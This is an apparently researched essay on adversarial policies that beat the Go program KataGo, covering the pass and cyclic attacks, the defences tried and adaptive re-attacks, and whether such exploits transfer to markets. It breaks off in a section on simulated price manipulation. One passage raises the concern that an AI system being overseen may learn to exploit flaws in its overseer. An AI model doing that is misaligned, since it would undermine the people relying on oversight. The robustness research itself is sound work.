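# Do exploits of game-playing AI carry over to markets and cybersecurity?

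## What did the attacks on Go programs show?

An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to make one particular opponent fail, rather than to play well in general. Researchers call the targeted AI system the victim. Work on adversarial policies is part of the study of robustness, which looks at how AI systems perform in their worst cases and not only on average. The best-known results come from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary that loses to human amateurs but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, at settings where KataGo outplays every human.

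The researchers who attacked the Go program KataGo warned that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could do serious harm. Some of the differences between Go and a market or computer network help an attacker, while others get in the way. To judge the warning, we need to know what the researchers did and where they got stuck.

### Go and the programs that play it

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point that touches it. A group with two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, is safe because the enemy can never fill both. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can compute perfect play, and every program must have weak spots.

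David Wu, who published KataGo in 2019, explained how it works in an interview published in March 2026 by Go Magic, a Go teaching site. KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces two main outputs, a rating of the plausible next moves and an estimate of each side's chance of winning. A tree search uses the network to look ahead. It tries a promising move, runs the network on the resulting position, tries the likely replies, and spends more effort on the lines that still look good. Each position the search examines counts as a visit, and more visits per move mean stronger play. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without any search plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best humans.

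KataGo learned by self-play, meaning games against copies of itself. It chose moves using a neural network and search, which together play better than the network alone. Training made the network more likely to choose those moves, the improved network made the search stronger, and the process repeated. By the time of the attack, this training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single Nvidia V100, a data-centre processor.

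Self-play seems likely to make a program robust as well as strong, because the next round of training should remove any weakness that a copy of the program can find. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real programs only approximate this ideal, and before these experiments it was hard to say how exploitable that left them.

Exploitability formally measures how much more the best possible opponent gains against a strategy than it would against perfect play. If u(a, v) is the average result that attacker a gets against victim v, and V is the result the attacker would get if both sides played perfectly, then the exploitability of v is the maximum of u(a, v) over all possible attackers, minus V. In Go, if the players swap colours evenly and a win counts as 1, V is one half, so exploitability is at most one half. Researchers can compute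 the maximum of u(a, v) exactly in some small games. They can't in Go, but any trained attacker gives a lower bound. If an adversary wins 97 games in 100 under these conditions, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.47.

### How to train the attacker

Researchers had tried this idea before 2023. In 2020 Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against simulated humanoid robots that had learned two-player contests by self-play. An adversary can often win such contests by provoking small changes in the victim's movements. But the robots played below human level, so their weakness might have reflected a lack of skill. Finbarr Timbers and colleagues (2022) moved to Go and attacked a replica of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program on which KataGo's design builds. Their attacker won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues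 estimate that this 800-visit victim played at least as well as a top-200 professional and was possibly superhuman, whereas KataGo was clearly superhuman at the settings they chose.

During a game, their attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its advantage comes from training, where it has what security researchers call gray-box access, meaning it can run the victim's network on any board position and read the output, but can't see the numbers inside the network. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this access, and KataGo is free to download. The victim is also frozen, so the way it plays doesn't change while the attacker trains against it.

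In ordinary self-play, a program learns from both sides' moves. In these attacks, the adversary repeatedly plays a victim whose network is kept fixed, and trains only on positions where the adversary is to move. If it also learned from the victim's moves, it would drift towards imitating the victim instead of exploiting it.

The attack also needed a different tree search. A normal search assumes the opponent will choose the same moves it would choose itself. That works against a copy, but an attacker would miss the blunders it is looking for. So whenever the adversary's search reaches a position where the victim is to move, it runs the victim's own network and samples a reply from the output. Wang and colleagues built two versions. One treats the victim as if it did no searching, while the other simulates the victim's whole search, which multiplies the computation required by the victim's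 search budget. The main results come from the first version, so the attacker won even though its model of the victim left out the victim's search.

The adversary's network starts with random weights, partly because the attacker has no access to the victim's weights and partly because a blank start encourages exploration instead of producing one more good Go player. A random network loses almost every game against KataGo, but it can still learn something from the losses because KataGo's training method also has the network predict things like which player will end up owning each point. Wang and colleagues also raised the victim's strength in steps. KataGo's developers publish old versions of the network, so the adversary first played an early one and moved on to a later one when its win rate passed a threshold. Once it reached the newest version, the researchers gave that version more and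 more visits.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) emphasizes that both this method and that of Timbers and colleagues require a lot of computation, because each runs a tree search inside the learning process.

### The pass attack and the cyclic attack

The first adversary this procedure produced took a small corner of the board and scattered a few stones through the large area that KataGo controlled. Human players would agree that such stones are dead and remove them. KataGo was trained to use the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which all stones still on the board at the end count as alive, and empty points in a region containing both colours count for neither player. KataGo's network passed when it was far ahead by the way humans usually score. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and it won under the Tromp-Taylor rules.

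This pass attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training it took 20.4 V100-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Its win rate fell quickly once KataGo could search. When KataGo used just eight visits, the adversary won 88% of games with the faithful model of KataGo's search, and 15% with the model that needed less compute.

Wang and colleagues then patched this vulnerability by hand, forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the outcome. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch hardly affected KataGo's strength. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

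They then repeated the procedure on the patched victim, which produced the work's most famous result. The new adversary steers KataGo into building a large group of stones that forms a closed ring. It surrounds the ring from outside while keeping a group of its own inside, and KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late to save the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate collapses late, often a single move before the capture.

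The cyclic adversary cost 2,223 V100-days, about six years of work for one processor and 14% of KataGo's training budget. It makes 600 visits per move. It also beats the original KataGo with the patch switched off, so the patch had not created the flaw:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games played |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
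| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The 72% was measured over only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the low eighties, but the downward trend is real. More search does help the victim, but few users would wait that long, since ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, used about a hundredth as many visits in matches against professionals. Extra search did not help the attacker in the same way. Its results were best between 128 and 600 visits and, if anything, got worse beyond that, which would be unusual for a Go player but is less surprising for a program that repeats one trick.

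### How to tell an exploit from better play

A high win rate alone doesn't show that an attacker exploited a weakness, because the attacker might simply be the stronger player. Wang and colleagues guard against this partly by counting compute, so that training a second KataGo for longer than the first doesn't qualify as an attack. They rely mainly on a test for non-transitivity.

The test is whether the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats a third player, and that player beats the adversary. If skill alone decided games, a player who beats KataGo would also beat everyone KataGo beats. A cycle therefore means that general strength can't explain the adversary's wins, and the remaining explanation is a weakness specific to KataGo.

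The third player in this case was Tony Wang, one of the paper's two lead authors and a novice at Go. He beat the cyclic adversary convincingly. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, adds a fair caveat: the adversary's search modelled Wang as if he were KataGo, so it planned for replies a beginner would never make. The team expected it to lose even with an accurate model of him, because it did so badly against versions of KataGo it had not trained against. Other novices also beat it during a month on a public Go server, where the same caveat applies. These losses are still evidence that the adversary is not good at Go, since a player of professional strength can beat a beginner without a model of how that beginner plays.

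In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo by two games to one, as 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다*. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth around 17 points, and had five hours on his clock, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. In the second game he chose an opening that filled up a large part of the board early and left the program less room to catch up. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he was given the handicap because humans no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. Shin also beats other people, so there is no cycle, and his win is evidence of great skill plus a head start. The amateur-level adversary, by contrast, won without a handicap, against settings at which no human would be expected to win by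 ordinary play.

The test requires the attacker, the victim and an ordinary competitor to meet under the same rules and be judged by the same standard. If that can't be arranged outside Go, an exploit and an honest advantage may produce similar results.

### Other programs, and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues next tried zero-shot transfer, using the attack against systems it was not trained against. The cyclic adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, which matters when citing the paper as evidence that such attacks "transfer". Still, an adversary this weak should lose every game against ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. The adversary also searched as if it were playing KataGo, but its opponents repeatedly made moves that KataGo would not have made.

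Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the adversarial program's strategy by studying its games, then used it himself without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server that had no connection to the team. He won even after giving the bot nine stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each ran at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used cyclic attacks on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the closed-source FineArt.

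So many programs shared the flaw, but the adversary's particular way of exploiting it worked much less well on programs other than its original target. The underlying idea was simple enough for a human to understand and adapt to other programs. This is the more worrying part of the result for closed systems, because an attacker could study a public program and then adapt the attack by hand. In this case, the person who did so was an expert, and the other programs he attacked were close relatives of KataGo, trained in much the same way.

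### Three defences and the new attackers

KataGo's developer responded within weeks of the first reports. From December 2022, 0.08% of the program's self-play games began from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the newest network won all 50 test games against the old adversary with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 V100-days against the repaired networks. Its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, though the second figure comes from only 40 games. An attack retrained after the defence is in place is called an adaptive attack, and it tests the defence harder and more informatively than the original attack does.

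In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues, including several members of the original team, applied that test to three defences. The table gives each new attacker's win rate against the defended program it was trained to beat.

| Defence | New attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 network | "Gift" adversary | 512 | 91% |
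| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 network | Retrained cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2024 network | "Big" cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | "Atari" cyclic adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | "Atari" cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
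| Vision transformer in place of the usual network | Retrained cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 and May 2024 networks are KataGo's own, trained with more than twice as much practice on cyclic positions as the May 2023 network. Cyclic attacks could still beat them. *Adversarial policies in Go*, on the same project's website, reports that the retrained adversary won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Its successor, which builds an oblong and unusually large ring, won more than half its games at 65,536 visits against the newer network.

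The gift adversary instead sets up a position where KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then needs to capture one in return. The rules forbid any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, so that capture is illegal, and a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the illegal moves. The adversary needed 6% of KataGo's training compute, but it does poorly against KataGo at high visit counts.

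For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a victim and an adversary in turn over nine rounds. In each round they trained the victim until it coped with the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the hardened victim. The victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself. At 256 visits, each victim quickly came to win over 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on and still resisted those from earlier rounds, but it remained vulnerable to the next one. The ninth-round adversary won 42% of games against the final victim at 65,536 visits, having used 26% as much compute as the victim had in total. Its ring differs from the earlier ones mainly in the minimal group it keeps inside, a difference that human players barely notice and can easily handle.

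The atari adversary leaves many of its stones in atari, meaning that the opponent could capture them on the next move. Tseng and colleagues trained it against the final victim without letting it see the eight intermediate ones, so it was like an outsider meeting a hardened system for the first time. With less than 5% of the victim's compute, it won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and training levelled off there after about 1,400 V100-days. Another adversary new to this victim, started from a later version of the original adversary, stalled in the same way. Against the undefended KataGo, the original adversary had progressed from low visit counts to high ones with little difficulty.

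If ten million visits take about an hour, then 4,096 take a second or two. A defender that had gone through the arms race and could spend a couple of seconds per move would have beaten this outsider almost every time. The same defender was still vulnerable to the ninth-round attacker, but that attacker had worked through every stage of the defence and used over five times the outsider's compute. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of those two advantages. Either would matter to anyone defending a real system, since an outsider can buy compute but rarely has every earlier version of the defence.

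The third defence replaced the type of network. KataGo and its relatives used convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods and might therefore struggle to recognise a ring that spans half of it. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which relates distant points directly. The program reached about top-human level at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. It still lost 78% of its games at 65,536 visits to a cyclic adversary retrained to beat it. It also lost 2.5% of its games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never been trained against a transformer, so convolution was not the root of the problem. However, the transformer program was weaker than KataGo, and the experiment leaves open whether a much deeper one would do better.

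Each defence made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute where several of the authors worked, stresses that the new attacks took more training compute than attacks on an undefended KataGo. During the nine-round arms race, the attacking side used 18 times as much compute as the defending side. Resisting a known attack takes little compute, but none of the three defences also resisted the next variant.

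### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

A later paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025), improved on these numbers with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The test used 24 openings from games in which the cyclic adversary had already drawn KataGo into forming a ring. The mixed network and a purely convolutional one each played every opening 30 times against that same adversary. The convolutional network lost to the attack in 70.44% of the games, the mixed one in 23.91%. The drop is large, but the attacker was the fixed one from 2023, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues tried would also have looked good against a fixed attacker. Ju and colleagues did not run the hardest test, which is to train a new adversary against their network.

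In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, because he and others kept adding examples by hand. He still calls the underlying problem unsolved. Rings come in many sizes and combine with other features of a fight, such as the number of free points around each group or the size of its eyes. There are too many combinations for anyone to cover with examples, so some rare arrangement will still defeat the network.

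KataGo has since become stronger. Its training site announced a large new network in April 2026, and its developers released transformer-based networks that summer. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that adopted these networks, says in *Transformers are here* that they will misread complicated fights less often. The release notes for the May 2026 version, KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list work on speed, compatibility and new training methods, but no new defence against adversaries. Nobody appears to have published a test of a newly trained adversary against the 2026 networks.

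The newest KataGo networks' higher ratings don't show that they are harder to exploit. Those ratings come from games among KataGo networks, and the original cyclic adversary would have ranked near the bottom of any ladder of human players even though it beat KataGo, which would have ranked at the top. It is quite possible that the newest networks are much harder to exploit, but it is also possible that a few thousand processor-days of computation would find another cyclic attack.

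### The conditions the attackers enjoyed

Go gave these attackers a clear reward because each game ended in an immediate, indisputable win or loss. The training process could therefore use every game as feedback on whether its latest change had helped. The legal moves were fixed and few enough to list, and the victim could respond only by playing one of them. Gray-box access let the adversary consult the victim's network during its own search, and because earlier versions of KataGo were published, the adversary could train against weak victims first and then stronger ones.

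The victim program was frozen during each attack, so it could not adapt as the adversary learned to beat it. The adversary that Tony Wang played had trained for 545 million steps, and its many thousands of early losses used up only computing time. KataGo's developer did add new positions to the program's training, but over months, and the researchers could always download the updated version and start again.

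Nobody was assigned to watch the games and stop play, overrule a move or refuse a suspicious opponent. A human Go player looking on would have seen the ring closing many moves before KataGo's estimate changed. Luring a Go program into a blunder is also legal, and the loser has no money to recover and no legal recourse.

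## Is Go an easy case for robustness or an unusual one?

The attacks on KataGo matter to traders and network defenders only if there is reason to expect similar failures elsewhere. The researchers expect them because Go should have been one of the easier places to build a robust AI system. Sceptics suspect that Go programs have a peculiar weakness, in which case we can learn little from them about other AI systems.

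### The argument from a favourable case

Tseng and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument. They list several features of Go that should help the defender:

- Go programs play far better than any human, whereas image classifiers and language models have struggled to surpass people.
- The attacker has few options, never more than 362 legal moves in a turn.
- Go is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. A program therefore spends its whole training facing an opponent that tries to beat it.
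- Robustness need not cost a Go program any of its ordinary skill.

"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" argues that if robustness fails even in Go, it will probably be harder to achieve in open-ended, real-world applications. The Go AIs' defenders also knew which attack to prepare for, and people can easily teach a novice to resist that attack.

Wang and colleagues had used similar reasoning when they chose to attack KataGo. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems were vulnerable too. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, adds that KataGo searches ahead. Tree search finds perfect play given unlimited time, so a program that searches should be harder to exploit than a neural network alone.

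Several researchers have drawn conclusions beyond Go. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Adam Gleave said that if researchers can't fix the problem in a domain as simple as Go, there is little near-term prospect of fixing jailbreaks, the prompts that get chatbots to produce harmful material they were trained to withhold. Stephen Casper of MIT called the Go work some of the strongest evidence yet that it is hard to make advanced models behave reliably. Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois was more cautious about what it implies for AI that outperforms people across the board, and thought the main lesson was how poorly we understand the systems we build. David Wu, KataGo's author, spoke only about Go, and called strong programs "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. In the FAR.AI essay *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), Gleave,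 McLean and colleagues warn that such flaws are a problem in high-stakes settings such as automated trading and critical infrastructure, where bad actors have an incentive to exploit them. They are more concerned about cases where one AI system oversees another, because the system being overseen may learn to exploit flaws in its overseer.

The rules of Go limit the number of moves and make the scoring zero-sum. Strong evidence shows that Go programs play better than humans, although the contrast with language models on this point has narrowed a good deal since the researchers drew it.

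Image classifiers seem to become less accurate on ordinary images when they are made more robust. On one set of celebrity photographs, a defence called DiffPure lowered this accuracy from 99.4% to 94%. In Go, strength and robustness don't conflict in principle, because a perfect player would be both the strongest and the hardest to exploit. Whether they conflict for a real network of limited size is an empirical question, and the evidence on it is less encouraging.

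Whether the Go result carries over to harder domains is also an empirical question, and the one researchers have tested least. Other evidence already shows that AI systems outside Go have exploitable flaws. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier, and the FAR.AI essay cites work by Ziegler and colleagues in which language models remained exploitable even after a lot of training against attacks. KataGo had an exploitable flaw despite being very capable, although many people had expected such flaws to disappear once systems became capable enough. This is good evidence against assuming that a strong trading program must be robust, but much weaker evidence that any particular trading program has a flaw that somebody can find and use.

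### Was the pass attack a real exploit?

*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the first version of the KataGo paper (2022), relied on the pass attack, in which KataGo ends the game too early. According to the abstract, the attack won more than 99% of games against KataGo without search, and more than 50% when KataGo searched enough to be nearly superhuman.

Many Go players were unimpressed, since KataGo would have won the published games under the rules people use. The games were scored under Tromp-Taylor rules, which are easy for a computer to apply because it doesn't have to judge which stones are dead. In a LessWrong thread also titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, one critic said he could just as well declare that five stones in a row wins and beat KataGo that way. In a Reddit thread started by xutw21, a commenter suspected that the attack exploited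 how people had documented and interpreted the rules rather than the model itself.

Much of the dispute was about which rules KataGo had trained under. One of the paper's authors replied on LessWrong that the network receives the rules as part of its input, and that the attack used rules from its training. KataGo's training version of Tromp-Taylor does remove some dead stones, but only inside territory surrounded by "pass-alive" stones, which would survive even if their owner passed on every turn. The surrounding stones in the published games were not pass-alive, so KataGo would have lost under its training rules too. A critic who had accused the researchers of switching rules checked the definition and withdrew the accusation.

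The critics had a stronger case about search. According to a participant in the thread, Wu could reproduce the mistake in the bare network, but it disappeared when KataGo searched even a little. This result falls far short of the near-superhuman claim in the 2022 abstract.

KataGo failed at a task it had trained for, but only in a weakened form that few people use. Gleave and colleagues still find the failure interesting, because KataGo was built without any knowledge of how people play and its safety under human rules was largely luck. They suspect the flaw lasted for years because it didn't affect games against people, who would otherwise have found it and had it fixed.

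The cyclic attack made the scoring dispute irrelevant to Go, since KataGo loses a huge group of stones under any rules. Similar disputes may matter more elsewhere. A computer that settles trades applies its rules exactly as written, so a program's losses under those rules stand unless somebody reverses the trade, even if the result looks silly.

The LessWrong thread also produced a good objection to the idea that a program can become robust without losing ordinary strength. Drivers trained on a road strewn with child-sized dummies and a few real children would learn to be extremely careful there, but they might also drive more slowly everywhere else or pay less attention to common dangers. Similarly, if KataGo's network uses some of its limited capacity to recognise bizarre traps, it has less left for ordinary play. In their arms race between attackers and defenders, Tseng and colleagues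 used a much higher share of adversarial games than KataGo's developer does, and said they were more willing than he was to give up some ordinary strength. If a real Go program has to give up strength to become robust, Go is a less favourable case than the argument assumes.

### Why KataGo misjudges large rings

Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and suggest attacking strong AI systems in other games to find out. Wu explained one possible reason for such a vulnerability in early 2023, in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong essay about the attack.

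The empty points touching a group of stones are its liberties, and a program has to count them to tell who is winning a fight. KataGo's network at the time was built from 3-by-3 convolutions, so in each layer, every point on the board received information only from the points right next to it. Information about the far end of a group had to travel from neighbour to neighbour over dozens of layers, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

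The easy way to count liberties under this constraint is to pass running totals along the group. If a stone has one liberty of its own and a total of three arrives from the east, then a total of four travels on to the west. In simplified form, if l(i) is the number of liberties next to stone i, and no two stones share a liberty, the total passed from stone i to its neighbour j is:

m(i→j) = l(i) + the sum of m(k→i) over all of i's other neighbours k

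When the group is a line or a branching tree, only one route connects any two stones. Each liberty is therefore counted once at each stone, and adding the incoming totals to the stone's own liberties gives the correct count, L.

In a ring, the totals keep circulating. After as many layers as the ring has stones, each of the two totals arriving at a stone includes every liberty in the ring, so the count is at least twice the true number, and it grows with every further lap. With this method, a ring of 20 stones with five liberties would appear to have at least ten after 20 layers. That would explain why KataGo plays elsewhere while the adversary closes in on the ring.

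To count correctly, the network would have to track where each liberty came from or which stones a running total had already passed through, which takes more capacity and is harder to learn. Training also rarely required this. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play they appear every few years and are usually reported in Go news. The network handles small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, because they are extremely common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

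Wu was more than 70% confident that convolutions and scarce data were the main reason for the flaw, though he allowed that some details might be wrong. KataGo stopped misjudging positions when he edited them to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, which supported his explanation. After its developers started a few tenths of a percent of training games from ring positions, its evaluations of many such positions also changed dramatically within two months.

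Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal signals for two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The signals were fairly similar at layer 25, then diverged sharply in a few places at layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the signals in those same places.

If convolutions were essential to the flaw, we might learn little from it about AI systems built in other ways. Wu said at the time that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. When Tseng and colleagues built one, ring attacks beat it too. It misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board, and it had learned only from its own games, so it can't have picked up the mistake by imitating a convolutional program. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a reader who had blamed convolutions conceded the point and guessed instead that some of the later attacks delay the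 disaster until it is too many moves ahead for the network to detect.

Still, the type of network seems to matter somewhat. The mixed design in *ResTNet* (2024) lost to the original cyclic adversary far less often than a purely convolutional network did.

The scarcity of rings in training is the part of Wu's explanation most likely to apply elsewhere. Any system that learns from experience gets little practice with rare situations, and an opponent can create those situations on purpose. But scarcity can't fully explain the losses, because the defended programs had plenty of practice with rings and still lost to new versions of them that humans find no harder to handle. The programs learned to deal with particular rings without learning a method that works for rings in general.

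Nearly all the reliable attacks on Go programs use some kind of ring. The gift attack is an exception, but it works poorly when KataGo searches deeply. Rings recur partly because researchers kept retraining the same attacker, but the atari adversary started from an early version that had not yet learned the ring strategy and still found a ring attack. The successful adversaries therefore look like repeated discoveries of one large flaw, which is weaker evidence about AI in general than a dozen unrelated flaws would be.

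### Why self-play leaves such gaps

Convolutions have largely been ruled out as the cause of the vulnerability, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. There was never much theoretical reason to expect self-play to produce an unexploitable program.

In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always learns the best reply to its current strategy moves from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. An opponent who knows where it is in the cycle wins every time. The safe strategy is to play each option a third of the time, and the program can approach it by learning the best reply to the average of all its past play. This method, called fictitious play, converges in two-player zero-sum games to an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy. KataGo's training has no such guarantee because it improves the latest network without computing an average.

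A Go program trained by self-play also shares its blind spots with its opponent. If KataGo overrates the safety of rings, so does the copy it trains against. The copy is unlikely to attack a ring it evaluates as safe, so the mistake rarely loses a game and training rarely corrects it. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that playing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration.

One critic, quoted in the *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* thread, called the failure of simple self-play "textbook level material" in the study of multi-agent systems. The researchers replied that most of the machine-learning experts they consulted had expected the attack to fail. Czarnecki and colleagues had made a respectable argument for that side in 2020, that real games like Go have fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles as players become more skilled. That may well be true among good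 all-round players, but an attacker doesn't have to play well overall.

Other training methods aim for an equilibrium directly. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which produced a poker program that beat professionals, tracks how much better each alternative action would have done at each decision, then chooses the actions with the highest tallies more often. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of its strategies over many rounds approaches an equilibrium. The method is hard to apply to very large games, but a related approach worked in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces whose game tree is 10^175 times larger than that of Go. Another method keeps a population of strategies and repeatedly trains new ones to beat a mixture of the old. Tseng and colleagues think methods like these might discover the cyclic attack during training and remove the weakness.

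These ideas are promising, but beating professionals doesn't show that a program can resist a trained attacker, since KataGo could beat professionals and still lost to such attackers. The nine-round arms race was a crude version of the population approach, and its final victim still lost 42% of games to the last attacker.

An equilibrium also offers protection only within the game the designers had in mind. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes attacks on agents trained by self-play in several small games, mostly versions of poker. One of the five training methods was a neural-network form of fictitious play. The attacker removed some of the victims' available actions, choosing the ones whose loss would hurt most, rather than playing against them in the usual way. In the smallest version of Leduc poker, with 50 possible states, the attacker's advantage over removing actions at random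 was 2.2-fold. In a version with 5,531 states it was 4.8-fold, and further training did not help the victims recover.

A Go player can't remove an opponent's options, but an attacker on a computer network sometimes can, for instance by taking a service offline. The growing advantage gives some support to the idea that robustness gets harder as a domain gets more complicated, but this evidence comes from one family of card games, all far smaller than Go.

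Markets pose a further difficulty for equilibrium methods. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. That guarantee no longer holds with three or more players, or when both sides can gain or lose together.

### The attacker's side of the comparison

The argument from Go rests on comparing how hard defense is in different domains, but an attack's success also depends on how hard the attacker's job is. Go made the attacker's job unusually easy because the victim stayed the same while the attacker trained against it, practice games required only computing time, and every game had a clear result.

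Some of the features that supposedly favour the defender also help the attacker. Having few legal moves leaves the defender less to guard against and the attacker less to search through. Zero-sum scoring gives the defender practice against hostile play, but anything that hurts the victim then helps the attacker by the same amount. In a market, by contrast, someone could trick a rival's program into losing money and gain none of it, because it all went to other traders.

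The conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the defender's difficulties alone. Moving from Go to a market might make defence much harder but increase the difficulty of attack even more. A trading program could then be less robust than KataGo by any laboratory measure and still be safer in practice.

Failures also have different consequences in other settings than in Go, where one captured ring usually decides the game. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* deliberately sets a low bar for robustness, counting it as solved even if attackers could permanently trick AI systems into handing over 10% more resources in a trade, as long as nothing catastrophic followed. Even by this standard, its subjective estimates are only a 20% chance that robustness is solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it is solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it is never solved.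 A trading firm would need a much stricter standard, because a 10% loss on each trade could ruin it.

Tseng and colleagues measure robustness in three ways: whether a program avoids losing blunders that a human would not make, how expensive it is to train an attacker against it, and whether it can overcome its weaknesses by using more computation during play. The defended Go programs clearly failed on blunders and had mixed results on the other two measures. For a firm facing attackers who want money, the expense of an attack matters most, since few people will spend more on an exploit than they expect to earn. The Go experiments offer little guidance on that, because the researchers never had to make a profit.

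## Can an attacker find an exploit when profits are noisy?

Every game the Go adversaries played ended in a win or a loss, and only the two programs' moves decided which. A trader who buys a share and sells it a minute later learns much less from the result. The trader may have profited from a good idea, or only because a pension fund happened to be buying. Traders call such random price movements noise. Noise is probably the most natural objection to applying the Go results to markets, because an attacker who can't tell a good trick from a lucky one can't learn which tricks work.

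### How many trades reveal a small edge

Traders count small price differences in basis points, or hundredths of one percent. Suppose a strategy earns μ basis points per trade on average, and individual trades scatter around that average with a standard deviation of σ. To tell this strategy apart from one that earns nothing, a trader needs about n trades:

n = ((z1 + z2) × σ / μ)²

The two z values come from the bell curve. z1 limits how often a worthless strategy passes the test by luck, and it is 1.645 for a one-sided test with a 5% chance of that mistake. z2 sets how often a strategy that works will pass, and it is 0.84 for an 80% chance.

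The trader needs about 15,500 trades to detect an edge of 1 basis point when the standard deviation is 50, but only about 155 if the edge is 10 basis points. In an even game, a player wins five times in a row by luck only once in 32 attempts, so five straight wins pass the 5% test. The Go attackers needed even fewer wins. A weak player without an exploit would essentially never beat KataGo, so even one win was worth investigating.

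The formula understates how many trades are needed. It treats trades as independent, though trades on the same day often rise and fall together, and it assumes that the trader is testing only one strategy. Among 1,000 worthless strategies, about 50 would pass a 5% test by luck. To keep the chance of even one such false success at 5%, z1 has to rise to about 3.9, and each candidate with an edge of 1 basis point then needs about 56,000 trades. This figure is only a rough guide for learning algorithms, which don't test candidates one at a time, but they can also mistake luck for a real edge. Failed experiments in a market also lose money, unlike practice games of Go.

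Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices reduce a strategy's average profit but not the noise. If a strategy earns 2 basis points per trade before costs and the costs take 1, confirming that it is profitable takes four times as many trades as it would without costs. Larger trades don't help, because they multiply profit and noise by the same factor. They also move the price against the trader, since a big buyer has to offer higher prices to find enough sellers.

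In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) tested how much noise a learning program can cope with. They simulated a market with a known flaw. Every order of v shares moved the price permanently, in proportion to v^0.1, so a large order moved it hardly more than a small one. A trader could therefore buy in many small steps, pushing the price up each time, and then sell everything in one order that pushed it back only a little. The simulation also included random price movements and a cost that grew with the size of each order.

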